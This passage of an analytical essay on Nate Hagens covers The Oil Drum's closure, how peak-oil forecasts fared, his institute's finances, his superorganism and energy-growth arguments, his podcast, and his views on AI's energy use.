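Other jokes concern finance. The convert explains that new credit requires hardly any natural resources, only some paper, ink and machinery, so society can print its way past any shortage. Few economists would defend that argument, but Hagens was exaggerating what he saw as the financial system's real practice of creating claims on resources faster than the resources themselves were produced. The fund also creates such claims. It expects to earn $50 million a year on $100 million of capital. Its promoters value those future profits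 at $500 million by discounting them forever at 10 percent, then offer them to the public at a "discount" for $400 million. Lehman Brothers, Hagens's old employer, had collapsed about eighteen months earlier.

In one joke, the convert recalls Berman's argument that Americans would not be able to afford most of their shale gas, because producers would need $10, $15 or $20 per thousand cubic feet. The convert answers, "But guess what – technology is getting better", which the reader is supposed to find naive. The joke now counts against Hagens, because the US wholesale price never averaged more than $5 over the next ten years.

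### Decline and closure

In November 2010, Hagens announced a reorganisation of The Oil Drum in *Towards a kinder gentler (smaller) Oil Drum*, published on Resilience. The site would return to energy and publish fewer, better articles. Three members of a new eight-person editorial board, which did not include Hagens, would have to approve each one. Drumbeat would appear three or four times a week instead of daily.

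He acknowledged that some readers would object to separating energy from finance, debt, ecology and politics, and added, "I happen to agree with these people." But he thought discussions of everything at once ended in circular arguments. Two contributors had already left around 2007 because, as one recalls in The Automatic Earth (2016), the editors did not want them to cover finance. The new policy left less room for the kind of essay Hagens wrote best.

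The reorganisation did not bring in enough new writers. The site had published almost 7,000 posts by November 2010, and the farewell article gives a final total of just over 7,500. That would mean fewer than 20 posts a month in the last three years, compared with about 100 a month before. The drop may have been smaller, since ISEOF's *THE OIL DRUM* gives the size of the archive as more than 8,000 articles.

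On July 3, 2013, Rembrandt Koppelaar announced in *An End to Eight Years of The Oil Drum* that the board had voted unanimously to turn the site into an archive because it had too few contributors and was expensive to run. Readers immediately offered money, articles and free hosting. One reader concluded from the lukewarm response to these offers that money was not the real problem and that a small group of people was simply tired. New articles kept appearing after the planned end date of July 31. Energy Skeptic dates one by Hagens, "Twenty (Important) Concepts I Wasn't Taught in Business School", to September 20.

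US oil production was rising fast, and critics saw the closure as an admission that peak oil had been a false alarm. Summers rejected this in a reply to a *Forbes* article. He blamed a "faulty management decision" made a couple of years earlier, presumably the 2010 reorganisation, and said it had nothing to do with peak oil. He did concede that the subject had become hard to write about, because depletion takes years and few readers want to see another satellite photo of drilling rigs in the Saudi desert. Staniford, who had left in 2008, compared his monthly production graphs to watching paint dry.

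The board's explanation and the critics' are compatible. A volunteer site needs people who feel the work is urgent, and by 2013 world oil production had been rising slowly for years without the crisis many of them expected.

### The forecasts and what happened

Forecasts of when world oil production would peak had always varied widely. In an August 2005 debate excerpted in Econbrowser's *Wall Street Journal discussion of peak oil* (2005), the geographer Robert Kaufmann said they ranged from Thanksgiving of that year to 2050. His own guess was 2015 to 2025.

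The most alarming forecasts on The Oil Drum failed quickly. A contributor writing as Ace expected production to begin a steep decline almost at once and the price to pass $200 a barrel by the end of 2012. Staniford cited this forecast in 2013 and conceded that the world had "not passed peak oil yet". He argued that the moderates had still done better than optimists such as the consultant Daniel Yergin, who had kept predicting fast growth and falling prices. The price had instead risen from around $30 to more than $100, and production had barely grown.

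That defence was reasonable in August 2013, but it did not last long. Staniford saw little prospect of oil staying below $100, because Saudi Arabia needed about that much to balance its budget and could always cut production to get it. In late 2014 the Saudis chose not to cut production. The international benchmark price averaged about $52 in 2015, and from then until 2025 its annual average exceeded $100 only in 2022. Staniford also forecast that OECD oil consumption would not return to its 2005 level, and so far it has not.

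Summers did worse, since he thought the shale boom had little substance and expected this to become clear by the end of 2013. US crude production averaged about 7.5 million barrels a day that year. By July 2015 it was 9.5 million, according to Peak Oil Barrel's *US Oil Production Nears Previous Peak*, and in both 2024 and 2025 it averaged more than 13 million. Predicting the 1970 peak was Hubbert's great success, and the peak is a standard part of Hagens's talks, but it stopped being the US record in 2018.

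Rapier was the most candid about this. He wrote that nobody on the site had predicted that hydraulic fracturing would reverse the decline in US oil production, and that anyone who had suggested it in 2005 "would have been laughed off the site". He included himself, although he had been right that 2005 was not the peak. He also thought that many of his colleagues had underestimated how much high prices would increase oil production.

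World production of all liquid fuels, including biofuels and liquids separated from natural gas, grew from about 85 million barrels a day in 2005 to more than 100 million in 2024. The peak-oil writers were closer to right about crude oil alone. Crude production rose from about 74 million barrels a day in 2005 to 83 million in 2018, and was about 82 million in 2024. Outside the United States, it was about 69 million in both 2005 and 2024. Practically all the net growth in crude therefore came from the United States, where everyone on The Oil Drum took declining production for granted.

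This supports Hagens's later claim that production elsewhere has been flat, but it doesn't prove that geology is the cause, because OPEC and its allies were holding back oil in 2024 and began to restore it in 2025. The early forecasts were wrong even under Hagens's looser definition of peak oil, a permanent gap between demand and the capacity to meet it, because in 2015 and 2016 producers had more oil than they could easily sell.

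### The institute

ISEOF outlived the website it was created to protect. Hagens wrote in 2010 that The Oil Drum had become unexpectedly popular, so its organisers wanted a corporation to take on the legal liability and a charity that could accept tax-deductible donations. He said the institute dated from October 2007 and its first board was Saunders, himself and David Goldberg, the volunteer engineer who kept the site running.

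That account is the earliest and comes from a participant, so October 2007 is probably the right date for the incorporation. ISEOF's *The Institute for the Study of Energy and Our Future* gives 2008, as do the institute's tax filings for its year of formation. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, says Hagens founded it in 2009. The mistake may come from the institute's tax-exempt status, which Gudsy, a charity directory, dates to July 2009. InfluenceWatch also says Hagens helped launch The Oil Drum, but Saunders and Summers launched it without him. The institute calls him "co-founder" on one page and "founder" in *Our Worldview*. "Co-founder" is the better word because the first board had three people.

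Hagens was apparently still on the board in November 2010, when he wrote that its membership would change by the end of the year. He had left by July 2013. The members who voted to close the site were Koppelaar, Goldberg, the geologist Euan Mearns and Brian Maschhoff, who wrote as JoulesBurn. The farewell article published that autumn calls Hagens the institute's "former President".

He may have returned within a year. Minneapolis College of Art and Design's *Nate Hagens @MCAD*, which advertised a talk in July 2014, lists him as a member of the institute's board. But it also says he was lead editor of The Oil Drum "until recently", about four years after he stopped, so the biography may have been out of date. He was certainly back by 2022, when he was president and Maschhoff was still a board member. None of these sources explains why he left or came back.

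In the 2023 tax return, available through the database 990Finder, Hagens appears as an unpaid president working two hours a week. The other two directors are Joan Diamond, a former energy executive, and Matt Kayhoe, a consultant. The institute had three employees. It now produces Hagens's podcast, and its income has grown quickly:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
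| 2020 | $632,846 | $484,369 | $317,999 |
| 2021 | $618,805 | $545,705 | $391,099 |
| 2022 | $560,032 | $594,579 | $356,552 |
| 2023 | $905,451 | $718,469 | $543,534 |
| 2024 | $1,860,945 | $977,070 | about $1.4 million |

The 2024 figures come from Impala, another database of nonprofits. For 2018, the institute filed the short form for charities with receipts under $200,000, so its revenue grew more than ninefold in six years.

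Nearly all the institute's money comes from donations, and a few donors give much of it. Cause IQ, which tracks grants, lists $500,000 from the foundation Wend II for 2023 and 2024, and $300,000 from the Community Foundations of the Hudson Valley. Impala reports one grant of more than $1 million in 2024. If the institute counted the whole grant as 2024 income, it would have run a loss that year without it.

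## Reality 101 and The Great Simplification podcast

Between the closure of The Oil Drum and the start of the podcast, Hagens mainly taught. His course at the University of Minnesota, "Reality 101: A Survey of the Human Predicament", was a four-credit honors seminar. Its catalogue entry consists largely of questions, such as where money comes from, how the economy resembles a hurricane, and why people want more than their neighbours have. Another is how many hours a student would need to generate the energy in a gallon of gasoline. A gallon holds about 34 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which would take about 500 hours by Hagens's estimate of what a labourer can do in a day.

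The course was running by February 2016, when Radio Ecoshock, a radio show about climate and energy, described it as a graduate class. The catalogue lists it as an honors course, which is better evidence of who took it. No source gives its first or last term. Hagens's biography on Resilience, last changed in November 2023, says he teaches the course, but his current biography at The Great Simplification doesn't mention it. If Kosmos is right that he taught it for eight years, it probably ended around 2023.

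Hagens's institute also made about four and a half hours of videos for the university's freshmen. ISEOF's *Energy, Economy, Money, Technology, Growth, Future* describes them as a "hologram" of the course. A 75-minute version, ISEOF's *Human Predicament*, covers the brain, the economy and the environment.

He wrote two books on the same themes with D.J. White, who founded the conservation group Earthtrust. *The Bottlenecks of the 21st Century*, a collection of essays, came out in September 2019, according to Radio Ecoshock. The second, *Reality Blind*, is available online, and The Great Simplification's *A State of the World Address* (2026) still recommends it to listeners.

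### From surplus to superorganism

Hagens had already written about net energy, impatience, status and debt, mostly in separate pieces. The course and the books combined these subjects into one story. *Economics for the future* (Hagens, 2020), a journal article, is the most compact version.

The story begins about 11,000 years ago, when a warmer and steadier climate let people in at least seven parts of the world take up farming. Farmers could grow more food than they ate, so other people could become soldiers, priests or clerks. Societies began to organise themselves around producing a surplus. Fossil fuels then enlarged the surplus enormously, and people used it to build more complicated societies, which need more energy just to keep going.

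Hagens compares the economy to a flock of starlings. Each bird does what its neighbours do, avoids getting too close, and flies towards the centre, and these rules produce the flock's patterns without any bird intending them. In his account, people cooperate to make money, stay within what their culture approves of, and spend the money on comfort and fun. Families, companies and countries do the same, and those that capture more energy tend to outcompete those that capture less. Hagens calls the result the superorganism, a world economy that seeks growth as an amoeba seeks food, with no one in charge.

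How literally he means this varies. In the hundredth episode of his podcast, he told the economist Kate Raworth that the superorganism is "not an actual biological entity", but in the 2020 article he credits it with "its own survival instincts" that override those of the people in it. The less literal version is more useful because it explains why a company that gives up profit to save energy may lose business to a rival, without assuming that the economy wants anything.

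Hagens treats debt as a claim on future energy, since everything money buys takes some energy to make. In an oil field, for example, cheap loans let the operator drill in places that would barely pay, so output rises now and falls faster later. He estimates that companies in the Bakken shale field had to drill about 750 wells a year at $7.5 million each, or $5.6 billion a year, just to keep production level. He thinks whole economies have done something similar since the 1970s, borrowing to consume things they could not otherwise afford.

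Eventually lenders lose confidence or energy becomes too expensive, and the economy shrinks to what its resources can support. Hagens calls this the Great Simplification. He would prefer countries to choose a lower level of energy use in advance and spend the best remaining fossil fuels on building renewable infrastructure, but he doubts they will, because markets and governments plan only for growth. In the episode *FAQs from Episodes 1–25 of The Great Simplification*, he says "the game is the plan" as he describes central banks playing whack-a-mole with one crisis after another.

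The step about debt is weaker than it looks. Hagens reports that each new dollar of global debt brings only about 30 cents of growth, and suggests that this figure is heading towards zero. But he also puts global debt at about 300 percent of GDP. If debt and GDP grow at the same rate, each new dollar of debt will come with about 33 cents of new GDP indefinitely. The 30-cent figure therefore mostly reflects how large the debt already is.

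A debt ratio that rose forever would be a problem, but the International Monetary Fund's measure of global debt fell from about 258 percent of GDP in 2020 to about 235 percent in 2024. Inflation caused much of the fall, and Hagens could fairly call inflation a quiet way of not paying people back. His description of shale is also out of date. He pointed out that shale producers had spent more than they earned for 19 quarters in a row, but from 2021 they generally made money, helped by higher prices and more cautious drilling.

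### Five hundred billion workers

The best-known number in Hagens's talks applies his estimate of 4.5 years of human work per barrel of oil to all the world's fossil fuels. The article puts the world's yearly use of coal, oil and gas at the equivalent of 110 billion barrels, so

110 billion barrels a year × 4.5 years of work per barrel ≈ 495 billion workers.

Hagens rounds this up to "more than 500 billion", compared with about 4 billion actual workers. The notes to Hagens's *Episode 100* give 400 to 500 billion.

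The figure of 110 billion barrels doesn't fit the other numbers in the article. Hagens says the world runs on a constant 17 trillion watts, or 149 trillion kWh a year. At his 1,700 kWh a barrel, that equals 88 billion barrels from all energy sources. Fossil fuels supply a little over 80 percent of that, or more than 70 billion barrels, which would reduce the army to about 330 billion.

That is still a vast number, but the more serious question is what it measures. Reducing the original eleven years per barrel to 4.5 assumes that machines turn 40 percent of a fuel's heat into useful work. A good power plant does, but a car engine doesn't, and a lot of fuel heats houses and furnaces, which people never did with muscle.

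Hagens's own example of milking cows suggests that a barrel of oil saves far less than four and a half years of labor. Milking one cow by hand takes 120 hours a year. With simple electric machines it takes 27 hours and 1,100 kWh, so the electricity saves 93 hours. At that rate, the 1,700 kWh in a barrel would save about 144 hours, or sixteen nine-hour days, even if no energy were lost in generating the electricity. The two estimates differ because machines use far more energy than muscles do for the same job. Hagens himself says they use hundreds or thousands of calories of fossil energy for each human calorie.

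The cow example does support his point about price. At 5 cents per kWh the electricity costs $55 a year, and it replaces labour worth $465 at the article's rate of $5 an hour. Energy that cheap allows higher wages, higher profits and cheaper milk, and a society loses some of all three if energy becomes expensive. Hagens's argument depends only on this effect, and the comparison to billions of workers makes it memorable but adds little support.

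### Can growth separate from energy use?

The thesis depends heavily on the claim that economies can't grow without using more energy. If they could, depletion would be a problem for oil companies but not necessarily for everyone else. Hagens told Raworth that GDP has a 99 percent correlation with energy use and a 100 percent correlation with materials. The article gives 99.4 percent for energy, based on world figures from 1965 to 2012.

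Almost any two things that grow steadily will show a correlation that high, so it isn't decisive. If an economy grows by 3 percent a year and its energy use by only 1 percent, after 47 years it will need 60 percent less energy for each dollar of output. The correlation between output and energy use will still be about 99 percent. The actual decline in energy per dollar was smaller, from 11 megajoules to 8 over the same period by Hagens's figures, or about 0.7 percent a year.

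Economists call this relative decoupling, meaning that energy use grows more slowly than GDP. In absolute decoupling, GDP grows while energy use falls. Hagens writes that GDP and energy use must rise "in lockstep", but he also endorses a rule that a society's energy use grows with the three-quarter power of its GDP, much as a large animal uses less energy per kilogram than a small one. By that rule, doubling GDP takes only 68 percent more energy, which is relative decoupling, so the two statements can't both be right.

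His better evidence is that the world has never achieved absolute decoupling for long. To a close approximation,

growth in energy use = growth in GDP − yearly fall in energy per dollar.

If the economy grows by 3 percent a year, energy per dollar has to fall by about 3 percent a year just to hold energy use level. The International Energy Agency put the fall at about 2 percent a year in the 2010s and about 1 percent in both 2023 and 2024. Those rates are too low to stop energy use from rising, though they are higher than the 0.3 percent Hagens gives for 2000 to 2012, partly because the agency's way of comparing incomes gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries.

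In 2020, Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies of decoupling and reached conclusions fairly close to Hagens's. They found that relative decoupling was common for materials and carbon emissions, but lasting absolute decoupling was rare. They also found that GDP tracks "useful exergy", roughly the energy left to do work after losses in engines and power plants, much more closely than it tracks the raw energy in fuel. Countries had saved raw energy mainly by wasting less of it in conversion.

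That finding can support either side. An electric car uses about a third of the energy of a petrol car over the same distance, and a heat pump delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. A country that electrified its cars and heating could cut its raw energy use sharply without anyone travelling less or living in a colder house. Hagens's statement that "energy can only be substituted by other energy" is wrong in such cases, as it is when someone insulates an attic. But a country can make each of these savings only once. If growth continues afterwards and useful energy still rises with it, total energy use will start to climb again, though more slowly and from a lower level. The dispute is about how long the savings could delay that climb, and a past correlation can't resolve it.

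An economy can emit less carbon even while using more energy. Hagens dismissed the twenty-odd countries that had cut emissions while growing because, he said, they had moved their factories abroad. That explains only part of the decline. In 2023 Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel counted the emissions from making a country's imports as its own, and still found eleven rich countries whose emissions fell as their economies grew between 2013 and 2019. But Hagens was right that the cuts were far too slow, since Vogel and Hickel calculated that at those rates the countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 percent.

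Renewables have grown faster than he expected. In the 2020 article he argued that they only add to fossil fuels, and noted that electricity demand grew more in 2018 than all the world's solar panels could supply. In 2024 solar panels produced nearly twice as much electricity as that year's growth in demand. In the first half of 2025, according to the think tank Ember, new solar and wind output exceeded the growth in demand and fossil generation fell slightly. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, and total fossil fuel consumption reached a record in 2024.

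### Muddling through

Someone can accept much of this and still not expect a Great Simplification. *Two Murphys, Part 2* (2026), a post on physicist Tom Murphy's blog Do the Math, includes the suggestion that the most likely future is a long muddle, in which growth and stagnation alternate while the energy system slowly changes. This period may already have begun. Such slow growth would strain pensions and government budgets but would not force societies to become simpler.

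It is hard to say whether such a future would prove Hagens wrong, because he has never committed to a date, depth or single cause. His October 2026 monologue "7 Ways Growth Ends" includes war, social unrest, ecological damage and outside catastrophes, according to the episode list for The Great Simplification's *Frankly*. If any lasting slump counts, whatever its cause, the forecast can hardly fail. The claim that scarcer energy in particular will end growth is more interesting because it could turn out to be false.

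Hagens has discussed whether he could be wrong. In April 2024 he recorded a list of 17 things he was "100% certain" about, though the notes from The Great Simplification show that he began with the human tendency to be overconfident. On September 11, 2026 he released an episode, "What Would Change My Mind?", about what would make him give up his thesis. He had also announced a series called "How Could I Be Wrong", but by November 20 no episode had appeared under that title.

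The 2020 article makes some testable predictions. Hagens wrote that the world was unlikely to grow its economy while replacing fossil fuels with low-carbon energy, and that leaders were unlikely to prepare for the end of growth before it came. The first prediction would look mistaken if fossil fuel use fell for, say, five years in a row without a recession, which has not happened so far. Few politicians have campaigned on a smaller economy, which is consistent with the second prediction.

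He used to think that electing the right people or improving technology or policy could turn things around. In a December 2025 episode, Hagens (2025) said that he still wants all of these but considers the "biophysical weight of our situation" too heavy for them to prevent a simplification. He now hopes to improve the "initial conditions", so that more people understand what is happening and have tried other ways of living by the time the simplification arrives. This goal makes the podcast more important to him, but also makes its success almost impossible to measure.

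### The podcast

The Great Simplification started in 2022 with long interviews, and Hagens soon added other formats. "Frankly" is a short monologue, usually released on Fridays. "Reality Roundtables" bring several guests together, and "Wide Boundary News" covers current events. There is also a 32-minute animated film called The Great Simplification. By mid-November 2026, Hagens had released 242 numbered interviews and 167 monologues.

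The size of the podcast's audience is harder to establish. The Great Simplification's *Get in touch* advertises 300 hours of content and a rating of first in the world in "Earth Sciences", but doesn't name the chart. The category is small, so a high rank in it is weak evidence of how many people listen. A call for questions in 2024 drew more than a hundred (The Great Simplification, 2024).

The podcast's subjects have spread well beyond energy. In the autumn of 2025, Hagens published episodes about geoengineering, Indigenous knowledge, loneliness and the fear of death. Then war in the Persian Gulf brought him back to his original subject. He released "Oil 101", "Oil 201" and "Oil 301" on three consecutive days in April 2026, according to Play Podcasts. Later that month, Murphy and White joined him to argue against colonising space.

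In late October the oil analyst Rory Johnston returned to explain that refiners' margins on diesel were five or six times their usual level because of the Iran war and Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries. Poor countries were suffering most. China had eased the shortage by cutting its crude imports by 45 percent. The crisis illustrates how much depends on oil, as Hagens has said for twenty years. But it is poor evidence for depletion, because the oil was still in the ground and people were fighting over the means of extracting and refining it. China's cut also suggests that a large economy can adjust more than he tends to allow, at least for a while.

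### Artificial intelligence

AI became a regular subject through Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on threats to civilisation. He and Hagens had already recorded several long conversations when they turned to AI in May 2023. In the third, they had set out to expand their shared account of the human predicament. Hagens said in 2026 that Schmachtenberger's episodes on AI's risks were still the most watched in the show's history.

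Hagens's basic worry about AI follows from his idea of the superorganism. If companies compete for profit and profit takes energy, AI that helps them compete will help them use more energy. Greater efficiency may not prevent this, because people often run something more when it becomes cheaper to run, an effect that economists call the Jevons paradox. In early 2025 he discussed seven large-scale risks in The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Lost Ark* and called the race towards superintelligence an "Icarus moment".

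He gave his fullest account in *A Country of Geniuses* (Hagens, February 2026), which responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens said he was "not an AI expert, not remotely", and accepted most of the dangers Amodei listed, but he objected that the essay contained almost nothing about energy, water or materials. He also thought people worried too much about whether AI models have the right goals and too little about the courts, regulators and companies that decide how to use them.

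The physical objection is strongest against Amodei's forecast of economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. At 10 percent, the economy doubles in about seven years. If energy use per dollar of output kept falling by 2 percent a year, as it did in the 2010s, world energy use would roughly double in a decade. AI might change the relationship between growth and energy use, but someone who expects such growth ought to explain how.

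Hagens wrote in a 2020 article that computers, phones and networks used over 15 percent of the world's electricity, but later estimates are nearer 4 percent. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent in 2024 and expected that share to roughly double by 2030. That much demand is enough to overload a local grid and raise people's bills, but not to exhaust the world's energy.

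Hagens describes his argument about debt as his most speculative. He suspects that governments are betting on AI because they see no other way to grow out of their debt. If the bet fails, he expects the financial system to break under promises that can't be kept. If AI produces a new surplus in time, "the system will survive in some new form". This is a large concession from someone who has long argued that technology mostly creates new ways to use energy, because it allows that the simplification could be postponed. But he has not become more optimistic. In October 2026 he returned to Icarus and warned of trillions of "cognitive workers" entering a world that already uses too much.
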